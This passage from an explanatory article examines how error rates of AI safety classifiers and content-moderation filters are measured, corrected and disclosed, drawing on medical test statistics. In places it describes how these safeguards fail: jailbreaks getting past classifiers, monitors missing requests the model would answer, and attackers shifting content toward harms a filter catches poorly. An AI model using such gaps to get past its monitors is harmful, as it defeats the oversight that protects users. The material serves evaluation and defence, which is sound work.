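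Older moderation services did far worse. Perspective, Detoxify and OpenAI's Moderation API had F1 scores of 0.5% or less on the specialist prompts, so they flagged almost none of the harmful ones. They were built to detect content like insults, threats and hate, which a polite request for help with fraud doesn't contain, so these scores are weak evidence of how well they would do at their intended task.

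### A choice of threshold

The miss rates in the last table depend on where each developer set the threshold. ShieldGemma missed 90% of the harmful specialist prompts and Llama Guard 3 missed 42%, but ShieldGemma raised almost no false alarms, whereas Llama Guard 3 flagged 9% of harmless prompts. Choi and colleagues repeated the comparison with each guard's threshold set to flag 5% of harmless prompts. ShieldGemma then missed 45% and Llama Guard 3 missed 49%. An unsuitable default threshold therefore accounted for about half of ShieldGemma's misses, though a guard that misses 45% is still weak.

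Aegis-Guard's developer deliberately chose which error each of its two versions would favor. Both versions come from the same base model and the same dataset, which has a middle category for content that "needs caution". The Defensive version treats this category as unsafe, and the Permissive version treats it as safe. On specialist prompts, the Permissive version misses more than twice as many harmful prompts as the Defensive one. With the false alarm rate fixed at 5%, the two catch nearly the same share of harmful prompts (75.6% and 75.4%), so they are about equally good at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones and differ mainly in policy.

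Newer guards can leave this choice to the operator. Qwen3Guard, for example, labels content safe, controversial or unsafe. Counting "controversial" as unsafe lowers the miss rate and raises the false-alarm rate, so a published score for such a guard means little unless the tester reports how they counted that label.

Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, compared several guards, including two of their own, on F1 and on harmless prompts that sound harmful. For each benchmark, they counted "controversial" as safe or unsafe, whichever gave the higher F1, so the F1 scores don't reflect one fixed setting. They took this practice from Qwen3Guard's developers. The last column covers 1,000 especially difficult harmless prompts.

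| Guard | F1, English prompts | Harmless prompts flagged, difficult set |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B | 89.9% | 82.2% |
| Polyglot-DC2-Guard | 88.9% | 7.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 86.3% | 90.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 75.8% | 10.6% |

Qwen3Guard and Polyglot-DC2-Guard are one point apart on F1, but Qwen3Guard flagged eleven times as many of the difficult harmless prompts. The researchers who ran this comparison also developed Polyglot-DC2-Guard, so the results may favor it. Among the other three guards, the two with high F1 also flagged more than 80% of these prompts, while the one with low F1 flagged about 11%. This contrast is harder to attribute to the researchers' interests. An operator who chose by F1 alone would not have known about these false alarms. Qwen3Guard flagged only 24% of a second set of harmless prompts, so its false-alarm rate also depends heavily on which harmless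 prompts it is tested on.

### From stance to safety classifiers

All three of Kotte's small models underused the label "against" in stance classification, but this does not establish that classifiers for hate speech or misuse will mostly miss it.

Kotte's other results contradict this. Mistral, which missed much of the opposition to abortion, leaned heavily towards false alarms on hate speech but towards misses on offensive language, a closely related task. Even within one model, the direction of error on one task didn't predict the direction on another. In Hu's results, the direction also varied between models. All of the general-purpose models in the main ranking had been trained to follow instructions, but three leaned towards false alarms and two towards misses.

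Stance labels also don't translate naturally into moderation labels. Opposing or supporting a policy doesn't correspond to being harmful or harmless, and many stance classification errors involve "neutral", a label that a two-way filter doesn't have. A classifier's miss rate for opposition is therefore not a valid estimate of how much hate speech or misuse a moderation filter misses.

Kotte's results still give a developer of moderation classifiers a reason to count errors in each class, because that lesson depends only on arithmetic. They give no reason to expect a higher error rate on the harmful class. For moderation, the tests by Hu and by Choi and colleagues are stronger evidence on both points because they directly measure error rates on harmful and harmless content.

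### What developers disclose about deployed filters

All the figures so far come from researchers who tested open models or ran other companies' models on public benchmarks. The filters that protect the most capable systems are closed, so outsiders depend largely on what the developers publish.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports separate results for harmful and harmless biology prompts. The harmful ones fall into two groups, "severe" and "dual use" (research that could serve either good or bad ends). The prompts come from synthetic data kept out of training, from testers who tried to elicit harmful answers, and from real use. The results cover only the model's own refusals, which OpenAI supplements with separate misuse monitors. Expressed as error rates, they are:

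| Model | Unsafe answers, severe | Unsafe answers, dual use | Refusals, benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 4.2% | 7.4% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.7% | 8.9% | 1.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.2% |

Reporting separate scores for harmless and harmful prompts is the most useful form of disclosure among the examples here. GPT-5.6 Sol refused far fewer harmless prompts than GPT-5.5 Thinking, but it gave unsafe answers to more prompts in both harmful groups. Averaging the three scores would have hidden this decline in safety, because the average rose from 93.4% to 94.8%.

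GPT-6 Astra then almost eliminated unsafe answers to severe prompts but refused twice as many benign ones. Judging by both rates, Astra doesn't seem to be simply a stricter version of Sol. The separation between severe and benign prompts, calculated with the signal-detection formula, rose from about 3.9 to 4.9, although a handful of prompts could shift these estimates when the error rates are so close to zero.

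Other safety results in the card take different forms. For cybersecurity, OpenAI averages scores between 0 and 1 across eight sources of test conversations and separately measures whether the model still completes legitimate defensive work. For users under 18, it scores how well the model follows stricter rules in six categories, such as self-harm and sexual content. OpenAI warns that its tests with challenging prompts don't show how often errors occur in ordinary use, because it built them from cases that earlier models handled badly.

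Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a classifier that screens users' requests to Claude Fable 5 and the model's answers. When the classifier detects a restricted area of biology in either, the system sends the request to a less capable model, Opus 5. Anthropic calls this a fallback. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, accepting many false alarms because misuse could be catastrophic. In August 2026 it rewrote the classifier's rules, retrained the classifier, and reported that fallbacks in its tests had fallen by about 85%. It did not report a miss rate, saying only that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research.

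The 85% figure is a change in the total number of flags, not a false-alarm rate or a miss rate. When harmful requests are rare, that total contains almost no information about misses. Suppose 100 of 10,000 biology queries are harmful, and a classifier with a separation of 3 flags 20% of the harmless ones and misses 1.5% of the harmful ones. Raising the threshold until the classifier flagged only 3% of harmless queries would reduce flags by 82% but increase the miss rate to 13%. Improving the classifier so that it flagged 3% of harmless queries and still missed only 1.5% of harmful ones would reduce flags by 81%.

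These numbers are hypothetical. Anthropic says its classifier became better at telling benign queries from dual-use ones, which would be the better of the two cases, but the published figure can't confirm this. Anthropic could test the claim by comparing miss rates on the same set of harmful prompts before and after the update.

Anthropic openly prefers its classifiers to err toward false alarms. It uses the term "safety margin" for requests that are probably harmless but that the classifier blocks anyway, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. At the launch, it acknowledged that it had tuned the safeguards to be stricter than would be ideal. For Fable 5.1, it chose a wider margin in cybersecurity because the model had become more capable, but reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 lean in the opposite direction.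 An operator that considers one miss potentially catastrophic has good reason to tolerate many false alarms, and each false alarm does less harm when the request falls back to another model than when it is refused.

Anthropic has published figures for both kinds of error in its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen Claude's inputs and outputs. Manohararajah and Thangarasa summarise the results. On 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round the model's safety training, the success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. On real traffic, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points. The 4.4% resembles a miss rate for the whole system and the 0.38-point rise resembles a false-alarm rate for the classifiers, but they come from different data.

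Neither figure measures precision, the share of flagged queries that are real attacks. If the two figures are the system's error rates and one query in 10,000 is a jailbreak, that share would be only about one in 40. Manohararajah and Thangarasa quote a much lower false-alarm rate for a later version of the system, 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of traffic, but no miss rate.

The later version works in two stages, as do OpenAI's biology safeguards for GPT-5. A classifier that takes little compute screens all traffic, and a stronger one judges what the first has flagged. This design reduces false alarms but adds misses, because a harmful item gets through if either stage overlooks it. If each stage catches 95% of the harmful items it sees, the pair catches about 90%. If the first stage flags 8% of harmless items and the second wrongly confirms 5% of those, the pair flags 0.4% of harmless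 items. An operator can reduce the misses by making the first stage very sensitive. A sensitivity figure for the second stage alone would leave out the harmful items that the first stage missed.

Google DeepMind uses a related design to look for cyberattack requests to Gemini. According to Manohararajah and Thangarasa, a small classifier reads the model's internal activations and passes about 8% of traffic to a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They report that the combination beats Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. This single blended comparison shows that the design is efficient, but an operator cannot learn from it how many attack requests the system misses or how many legitimate ones it blocks. They also note Google DeepMind's finding that such classifiers do little against attackers who adapt to them.

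Security is one reason for not publishing detailed error rates. Hu notes that error rates for each type of harm could help someone find a moderator that misses a particular type, and OpenAI keeps information that might help attackers in an internal report. A false-alarm rate is also easier to obtain than a miss rate, because ordinary traffic is mostly harmless and users complain when a filter blocks them.

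Social platforms face a legal duty to publish something. The EU's Digital Services Act requires them to report indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error of their automated moderation, and the largest platforms must break the accuracy indicators down by language. The Act itself doesn't specify which error rate to use. For the filter in the first example, which flagged 60 of 100 harmful messages and 99 of 9,900 harmless ones, a platform could report any of these:

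| Possible meaning of "error rate" | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless messages flagged | 99 / 9,900 | 1% |
| All wrong decisions | 139 / 10,000 | 1.4% |
| Harmful messages missed | 40 / 100 | 40% |
| Flags that were wrong | 99 / 159 | 62% |

A platform that measured its filter's errors by counting successful appeals would mostly count false alarms, because people are much more likely to contest the removal of their own post than to notice a harmful one that the filter left up.

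## Whether measured error rates hold in deployment

A filter's error rates on a test set are useful to a platform only if the filter errs about as often on the platform's own messages. Medical teaching suggests that test error rates do carry over in this way. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* calls sensitivity and specificity "inherently stable measures of test performance" and contrasts them with predictive values, which change with prevalence. If this held for filters, an operator could measure both rates once, on a test set with plenty of harmful messages, then calculate the filter's precision on any platform from the share of messages there that are harmful.

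The claim is arithmetically correct if the messages in each class stay just as easy to recognise. But a platform where harm is rarer may well have different harmful messages as well as fewer of them. The same article mentions in parentheses that population factors can make both rates vary with prevalence, but sets this aside as an advanced topic.

### The spectrum effect

*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) traces the problem to Ransohoff and Feinstein, who observed in 1978 that a clinical study can misrepresent how a test performs in practice if its sick or healthy participants cover too narrow a range. A pregnancy test, for example, would look more accurate at an antenatal clinic than in the wider community. Nearly everyone at the clinic is either definitely pregnant or a friend or relative who very probably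 isn't, while the community includes women in the first days of pregnancy.

The effect arises because many conditions come in degrees. Doctors diagnose diabetes when fasting blood glucose reaches 7.0 mmol/L, and every measurement of glucose is slightly off. A small error can change the diagnosis for someone at 7.1 but not for someone at 12. Sensitivity therefore depends on what share of sick people are just above the threshold, and specificity on what share of healthy people are just below it.

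Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated changes in prevalence by shifting a whole population's values up or down while keeping the cut-off fixed. As prevalence fell, sensitivity fell because a larger share of the remaining cases lay just above the cut-off, and specificity rose because a larger share of the healthy people lay far below it. Each rate varied by about 30 percentage points. But prevalence alone didn't determine the rates. With 20% of people sick, sensitivity was 85% and specificity 95% in this population, but 98% and 99% in another where the sick and the healthy formed two well-separated groups.

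Their hypothetical example of a family doctor shows how this affects precision. About 10% of the doctor's patients with coughs and colds have a bacterial infection, and the doctor is considering a test for it. One study compared 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from its orthopaedic clinic, and found that sensitivity and specificity were both 97%. The doctor would therefore expect a positive result to be right 78% of the time. A second study tested the general population and found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which makes a positive result right only half the time. Both calculations use the correct prevalence, so adjusting for prevalence isn't enough.

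Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, covering 416 studies of medical tests, in which sensitivity or specificity changed significantly with prevalence in about one meta-analysis in three. On average, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each one-point rise in prevalence, while sensitivity showed no consistent trend. Some of the changes were large. Across studies of CT scans for blood clots in the lungs, sensitivity rose from 69% to 98% and specificity fell from 97% to 58% as prevalence rose from 25% to 82%.

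A larger body of evidence, 6,909 studies in 552 meta-analyses, shows that sensitivity tends to rise and specificity tends to fall as prevalence increases. The odds of detecting a sick person were 47% higher in the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence than in the quarter with the lowest, and the odds of clearing a healthy person were 53% lower. A test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in the lowest-prevalence quarter would have about 85% sensitivity and 81% specificity in the highest.

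These comparisons are between studies that differ in many ways. Having more sick people in a study can't by itself change the share of them that a test detects. Prevalence more likely reflects who the patients are, since specialist clinics see more advanced cases, and their patients without the disease often have symptoms that made another doctor refer them. *Tailored meta-analysis* adds that when studies disagree, their pooled average is unlikely to represent any particular clinic.

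If the medical trend carried over to moderation, a filter tested on a set in which half the messages were harmful would raise fewer false alarms in ordinary traffic than in testing, but miss a larger share of the harmful messages. The trend may not carry over, because the few harmful messages on a platform with little harmful content could be blatant and therefore easier to catch.

### Sensitivity as a weighted average

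An operator can calculate the effect of a changed mix when the class divides into known subclasses. If their shares of the positive class are w₁ to wₖ, and the filter's sensitivities for them are s₁ to sₖ, then

sensitivity = w₁ × s₁ + w₂ × s₂ + … + wₖ × sₖ

A filter's false-alarm rate is an average of its false-alarm rates on each kind of harmless message, weighted by how common each kind is. Its miss rate is the same kind of average over harmful messages. Either rate can change in deployment if the mix of messages changes, unless the filter does equally well on every kind of message being averaged.

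The change can be large, as *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) shows. The study tested 33 systems from 17 developers, including guards and general-purpose models prompted to act as filters. It tested 24 of these systems on 100 prompts for each of eleven kinds of harm and on 300 harmless prompts. OpenAI's free moderation service, omni-moderation, flagged 95% of the prompts about physical harm but only 38% of those about harmful manipulation, such as scams and misinformation.

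| Harmful prompts | Sensitivity of omni-moderation |
|---|---|
| Physical harm only | 95% |
| Half physical harm, half manipulation | 66.5% |
| One-tenth physical harm, nine-tenths manipulation | 44% |
| Manipulation only | 38% |
| All eleven kinds in equal parts | 74% |

The filter and its threshold are the same in every row. The overall figure of 74% would badly mislead a marketplace whose main problem is fraud. With only 100 prompts per category, each rate could be off by several points, but that is much smaller than the 57-point gap. Waibl and colleagues found a similar gap, 93% against 32%, when they used the service to judge models' answers instead of users' prompts.

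The mix can also determine which filter is better. The next table gives the share of harmful prompts that four systems flagged.

| System | All eleven kinds | Hate speech | Self-harm | Cyber | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 94.9% | 85.0% | 91.0% | 99.0% | 93.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.5% | 64.4% | 66.6% | 99.8% | 93.2% |
| omni-moderation | 74.1% | 76.0% | 87.4% | 90.0% | 46.2% |
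| Microsoft's analyze-text | 52.9% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 7.0% | 13.0% |

GPT-5.2 performs far better than analyze-text overall, but on a forum where the harm was half hate speech and half self-harm, analyze-text would catch 90% of it and GPT-5.2 about 66%. Waibl and colleagues ran analyze-text once and the other systems five times, so the analyze-text figures are rougher. Qwen3Guard, counting its "controversial" label as harmful, flagged between 85% and 100% of each of the eleven kinds of harm, so no mix of them could move its sensitivity by more than 15 points. An operator who can't predict which harms will appear has a reason to prefer a filter with even results over one with a slightly higher average. Across the tests of prompts and answers, Waibl and colleagues found that in 30 of 494 combinations of system and category, the system's detection rate for that category was at least 20 points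 below its overall rate.

The false-alarm rate depends on the mix of prompts in the same way. GPT-5.2 flagged 0.3% of the ordinary harmless prompts but 32.4% of the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak, a public collection whose harmless prompts resemble attacks. If one in a hundred harmless prompts were like those in WildJailbreak, the overall false-alarm rate would roughly double, to 0.6%.

Waibl and colleagues also left borderline content out of the benchmark, keeping only prompts that were clearly harmful or clearly harmless. This makes the labels more reliable, but it limits the test to the narrow range that Ransohoff and Feinstein warned about. Of the 24 systems, 19 flagged fewer than 1% of the harmless prompts. WildGuard flagged 0.3%, but it flagged 13% in Hu's tests, which included harmless prompts that sound dangerous. These two figures don't show what WildGuard would do on a given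 platform, and Waibl and colleagues didn't test any real traffic.

Subclasses can be defined by how the protected model would respond to a request, as well as by topic. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found that monitors generally catch fewer of the requests the model would answer than of those it would refuse.

### Correcting a count for known errors

A platform that only wants to know how much harm it carries can tolerate errors, because it can correct the count afterwards. Rogan and Gladen gave the standard method in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which warns that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of prevalence. It is the formula that turned Zephyr's inflated count of hateful tweets back into the true one:

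true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / J

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) both describe the correction for language models that grade other models' answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the corrected estimate becomes unstable when J, the sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate, is small. An error of one percentage point in the flagged share shifts the estimate by 1/J points, which is 1.7 points for a judge with a J of 0.6 but 10 points for one with a J of 0.1. When J is 0, the judge flags the same share whatever the prevalence, and the formula would divide by zero.

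The correction can also fail when a judge has very low sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that checked the conversations of AI agents handling transactions and recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns. On one set of conversations it flagged nothing. If a judge flags nothing and never raises false alarms, the corrected prevalence is zero whatever its sensitivity. Yet a judge with a 20% chance of catching each defect would miss all of them in about a third of samples containing five. The paper concludes that a flagged share near zero gives almost no information about the true share.

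With three or more labels, the correction needs the whole table of errors. For the invented stance classifier that made an even split look like a lead for supporters, the three reported totals are

reported for = 0.80 × for + 0.10 × against + 0.04 × neutral

reported against = 0.05 × for + 0.55 × against + 0.06 × neutral

reported neutral = 0.15 × for + 0.35 × against + 0.90 × neutral

Inverting the matrix of coefficients solves the three equations at once. The classifier labelled 94 texts as for, 66 as against and 140 as neutral, and the correction changes these counts back to 100 each.

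Oded (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, used an inverted matrix to correct averages, rather than totals, for about 2.7 million Reddit comments on the Israel–Gaza war. A small classifier labelled each comment pro-Israel, pro-Palestinian or undefined. On 1,057 hand-labelled comments, it mistook 12.9% of the pro-Israel ones for pro-Palestinian and 6.5% of the pro-Palestinian ones for pro-Israel. Such errors bring the two groups' averages closer together. Comments the classifier labelled pro-Israel had an average net score (upvotes minus downvotes) of 20.03, and those it labelled pro-Palestinian averaged 14.77. The correction widened this gap from 5.26 to 6.78. It also widened the gap in toxicity, where pro-Palestinian comments scored higher, by about the same proportion.

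Oded treats the observed gap as a lower bound and the corrected gap as an upper bound, and draws only conclusions that hold at both. This is sensible, but the bounds depend on assumptions. Oded names two: that error rates stay stable over the period, and that errors are unrelated to the quantity being compared. The second would fail if toxic or sarcastic comments were harder to classify.

Even if the error rates hold, neutral comments could make up a much larger part of each group in the full collection than they did in the test. The hand-labelled set has about 0.4 neutral ("undefined") comments for every comment that takes a side, while the full collection has about 2.2, by the classifier's own count. The matrix covers only the two sides, so it doesn't remove neutral comments that the classifier wrongly assigned to one of them.

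### What drift does to the estimate

The correction takes error rates from one set of items and applies them to another. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a language model judged whether remarks by different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. The researchers measured its error rates on 164 pairs built around AI-written reviews, then used those rates to correct results for 65,704 pairs, including pairs of human reviewers. They call it "a plausible but untested assumption" that the rates carry over.

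If the rates have changed since the measurement, the correction will be wrong by

[x × change in sensitivity + (1 − x) × change in false-alarm rate] / J

where x is the true share of harmful messages and J comes from the old rates. Suppose a platform uses omni-moderation when 2% of its messages are harmful, half of them about physical harm and half manipulation. It measures a sensitivity of 66.5% and a false-alarm rate of 2.3%, the rate in Waibl and colleagues' test, and keeps using these two figures. The table shows what it would see after various changes.

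| Change since the measurement | True share | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Flagged share | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 66.5% | 2.3% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Manipulation grows to nine-tenths of the harm | 2.0% | 43.7% | 2.3% | 3.1% | 1.3% |
| The same, and harm becomes more common | 3.1% | 43.7% | 2.3% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Harmless messages become easier | 2.0% | 66.5% | 0.7% | 2.0% | −0.4% |

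In the second row, harm seems to have fallen by a third, but only the kind of harm has changed. In the third row, harm has risen by half, and the filter now lets through 175 harmful messages in every 10,000 instead of 67. The flagged share and the corrected estimate are the same as before, so a manager who watched only those two numbers would miss the increase.

When 2% of messages are harmful, a one-point change in the false-alarm rate distorts the estimate 49 times as much as a one-point change in sensitivity. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how often the filter flags harmless messages and changes little when the filter starts to miss more harmful ones.

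### How an operator could notice

The simplest check is whether the estimated prevalence lies between zero and one. Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator, warns that an estimate outside this range is inconsistent with the assumed rates. This happens when the flagged share is below the assumed false-alarm rate or above the assumed sensitivity. Unless the cause is chance variation in a small sample, at least one of the assumed rates must be wrong. This check would catch the change in the last row of the table, but not the changes in the second and third.

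Rerunning the filter on a fixed set of labelled messages shows whether the filter has changed, for instance because a supplier has updated it. Oded chose a small classifier with a fixed decision boundary partly because commercial language models change between versions. But the traffic can change even if the filter stays the same, as in the third row, where the old test set would give exactly the same results as before.

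Moderators who review flagged messages can also track precision. In the last row it rises from 37% to 66%, a clear sign of change. In the third row it rises only from 37% to 38%, because the filter catches about as many harmful messages as before and raises about as many false alarms.

Sorting the confirmed hits by kind of harm does reveal that change. Manipulation makes up 29% of the hits at first and 78% afterwards. If the operator has measured the sensitivity for each kind separately, it can also correct the count:

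number of harmful messages = hits₁ / s₁ + hits₂ / s₂ + … + hitsₖ / sₖ

In the third row, 10,000 messages produce about 29 hits for physical harm and 106 for manipulation. Dividing these by the detection rates, 0.95 and 0.38, gives 31 and 279, for a total of 310 harmful messages, which is the true number. This version also does not require the false-alarm rate, because moderators have already removed the false alarms.

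The correction still assumes that the filter's sensitivity to each kind of harm stays the same. If the filter catches only 10% of a new type of scam, an operator who divides the hits by 0.38 would estimate about a quarter of the true number. A kind of harm that the filter never flags would produce no hits at all. People who want to get past a filter have an incentive to look for such gaps, so they may change the mix of harms on purpose.

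To find out whether a filter's error rates have changed since they were measured, the operator has to have people label a new random sample of current traffic and compare the error rates with the old ones. The sample must include messages that the filter didn't flag, because flagged messages alone can't show whether the rates have changed. Usher-Smith and colleagues similarly recommend developing and evaluating a medical test in the population where it will be used.

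The same labels can replace the old correction. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes an estimator called PPI++, which in this setting would be

estimate = harmful share of the labelled sample + λ × (flagged share of all traffic − flagged share of the sample)

with λ chosen to reduce random error. If the sample comes at random from current traffic, the estimate doesn't depend on error rates from an earlier period. How often to draw a new sample depends on how fast the traffic changes, but a supplier's update, a launch in a new country or a sudden shift in the kinds of confirmed harm would each justify one.

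## How to measure the miss rate on a rare class

A random sample of traffic contains many harmless messages and few harmful ones, so it measures the false-alarm rate much better than the miss rate. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, drew 1,000 random posts from 2025 and labelled 27 of them unsafe and the rest safe. Bluesky's default moderation service had flagged 6 of the 27 unsafe posts and none of the 973 safe ones.

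We can therefore be 95% confident that the service's false-alarm rate is below about 0.3%. The service missed 21 of the 27 unsafe posts, or 78%, but the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate runs from 58% to 91%. (A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in at least 95% of samples.) Estimates for smaller groups are even less precise. Ten of the unsafe posts contained harms that Bluesky labels mostly by software, such as sexual images. The service missed four of those ten, or 40%, with an interval from 12% to 74%.

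### The number of positives needed

Only positive items can be missed, so adding a million harmless posts to the sample would not narrow the confidence interval for the miss rate. EQUATOR Network's *Estimates of accuracy*, part of a reporting guideline for medical tests, recommends reporting an interval with every estimate. In its example, a scan detected scarred lungs in 89% of the 46 patients who had them, with an interval from 77% to 96%. The interval for the miss rate is therefore 4% to 23%.

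Even a perfect score leaves doubt. If a filter misses a share q of harmful messages, the chance that it misses none of m such messages is (1 − q)^m. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that a clean result leaves plausible:

highest plausible miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/m)

With 50 harmful messages and no misses, this is 5.8%. Solving for m gives the number of positives needed to show that the miss rate is below a limit q:

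m = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q), rounded up

*SemReuse* (2026), a paper on reusing language models' answers to database queries, uses the same formula to decide how many stored answers to check.

| Limit on the miss rate | Positives needed, with no misses | Random items needed at 1% prevalence | Random items needed at 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 2,900 | 29,000 |
| 5% | 59 | 5,900 | 59,000 |
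| 1% | 299 | 29,900 | 299,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 299,500 | 2,995,000 |

The last two columns are averages, since a random sample may contain more or fewer positives. They also assume that the filter misses none of them. If it misses one, showing that its miss rate is below 1% takes 473 positives instead of 299. A filter with a true miss rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of catching all 299 positives. A developer who expects to pass such a test should plan for a much larger sample.

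Kotte advises researchers to check a language model on a small labelled sample before using it at scale, and suggests that "50–100 stratified labeled instances" can reveal whether its errors would change a study's conclusion. This is good advice for errors as large as the ones he found. Zephyr missed 72.9% of offensive tweets. In a sample of 50 tweets, half of them offensive, it would miss about 18 of 25. The confidence interval for its miss rate would run from 51% to 88%, and even 51% is too high for a model used to count offensive tweets.

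The same sample can't show that a model is good. Mistral missed 5.1% of hateful tweets, so it would probably miss about one in a sample of 25, and one miss in 25 gives an interval from 0.1% to 20%. With 100 tweets, half of them hateful, three misses would give an interval from 1% to 17%. Even zero misses among the 50 hateful tweets would leave a miss rate of 5.8% plausible. With a hundred labels, an auditor can therefore detect a very bad misuse filter but can't establish that a filter is safe to rely on. Larger benchmarks have the same problem within each category. Waibl and colleagues used 100 prompts for each kind of harm, and five misses in 100 give an interval from 2% to 11%.

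The stratification Kotte mentions also matters, because if one message in 1,000 is harmful, a simple random sample of 100 will contain no harmful messages about nine times out of ten.

### Collecting the positives separately

Testers can avoid labelling 299,000 messages by collecting 299 harmful ones from another source and testing the filter on those. Sampling by class doesn't in itself distort either error rate, but testers still have to use the prevalence in real traffic to calculate precision.

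The harder problem is finding harmful messages that resemble the ones in that traffic. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a course text, warns that researchers who recruit sick and healthy people separately tend to get unrealistically clear-cut cases. The usual sources of harmful messages have similar faults. A filter's own past flags contain none of its misses, so testing the filter on them would give a sensitivity of 100%. User reports require someone to see the message and object to it, which rarely happens when a person privately asks a chatbot for help with a crime. Messages written by a language model may be more explicit than real ones, or share a style that makes them easy to detect.

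A larger sample doesn't correct for an unrepresentative mix of messages. Suppose a filter misses 2% of blatant harmful messages and 40% of disguised ones, and 70% of the harmful messages in real traffic are disguised. Its true miss rate is 28.6%. If a tester collects 10,000 harmful messages of which only 20% are disguised, the measured miss rate will be about 9.6%, with a 95% interval from 9.0% to 10.2%. The interval is narrow but far from the true rate because it accounts only for random sampling error. The US Food and Drug Administration notes in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) that adding subjects does nothing to reduce bias.

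Testers can also search real traffic for messages that a filter probably missed. Singh and colleagues took 336 image posts that Bluesky's service had flagged and searched 40 million posts for the most similar unflagged post to each. They ran these matches through a reconstruction of Bluesky's automated rules, which left 289 unflagged, and judged 36 of those unsafe. In 22 of the 36, the image classifier had detected something relevant but scored it below Bluesky's threshold. The other 14 had high scores only in categories that Bluesky's rules don't use, so catching them would require new rules, whereas a lower threshold might catch the 22.

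A search for likely misses can show that a kind of error exists, which is useful for repairing a filter, but it doesn't give a miss rate, which is the share of unsafe posts that the filter misses. Singh and colleagues describe the 36 posts, 10.7% of the 336, as a lower bound on the loss of sensitivity, but most of the 336 were safe, so 10.7% is not a miss rate. Measuring how common the error is requires a sample in which each post had a known chance of being selected.

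### Checking mostly what the filter flagged

Moderators review flagged messages every day, so platforms already have many labels. Using these labels to calculate sensitivity causes verification bias, which arises when flagged items are checked more often than unflagged ones. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review in which 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals had this bias.

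In a hypothetical example, a filter screens a million messages and flags 1,000. Moderators check all 1,000 and find 200 harmful. They also check a random 2,000 of the 999,000 unflagged messages and find one harmful.

| | Messages | Checked | Found harmful | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Unflagged | 999,000 | 2,000 | 1 | about 500 |

The moderators have seen 201 harmful messages, of which the filter flagged 200. A naive calculation gives a sensitivity of 99.5%. But each unflagged message they checked stands for about 500 that they didn't, so the one harmful message they found suggests about 500 misses in all:

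sensitivity = 200 / (200 + 999,000 × 1/2,000) = 29%

Begg and Greenes published this correction in 1983. It scales up the results from the checked cases in each group, flagged and unflagged, to estimate what checking every case would have found. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a medical example in which the correction lowers the sensitivity of a cancer scan from 91% to 57% and raises its specificity from 58% to 91%. Without the correction, the scan would have seemed good at finding cancer and poor at clearing healthy people, when the opposite was true.

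The corrected figure of 29% is right on average but very uncertain. Finding one harmful message in a sample of 2,000 is compatible with 13 to about 2,800 harmful messages among all the unflagged ones. The interval for the sensitivity therefore runs from 7% to 94%, even though the moderators checked 3,000 messages.

A single message can also change the estimate a lot. If the moderators had found two harmful messages, the estimated sensitivity would have been 17%, and if they had found none, it would have been 100%. When the filter has missed 500 harmful messages, a random sample of 2,000 contains none of them 37% of the time, and the auditor would then report 100% sensitivity for a filter that misses 71% of harmful messages.

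Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in medicine. In their example, the corrected sensitivity was 77% with two missed cancers among 40 checked patients, 87% with one, and 100% with none. They also examined a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. One missed case would have reduced it to 70%.

The correction assumes that moderators check a random sample of unflagged messages. It fails badly if they check the ones that users report. Suppose users report 500 unflagged messages and 100 are harmful. Applying that 20% to all 999,000 unflagged messages would imply nearly 200,000 misses. Counting only the 100 known misses would give a sensitivity of 67%, but would leave out every harmful message that nobody reported. If selection depends on other recorded information as well as the filter's decision, statisticians can sometimes adjust for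 it. But de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, point out that no one can tell from the collected data whether unrecorded reasons also affected the selection.

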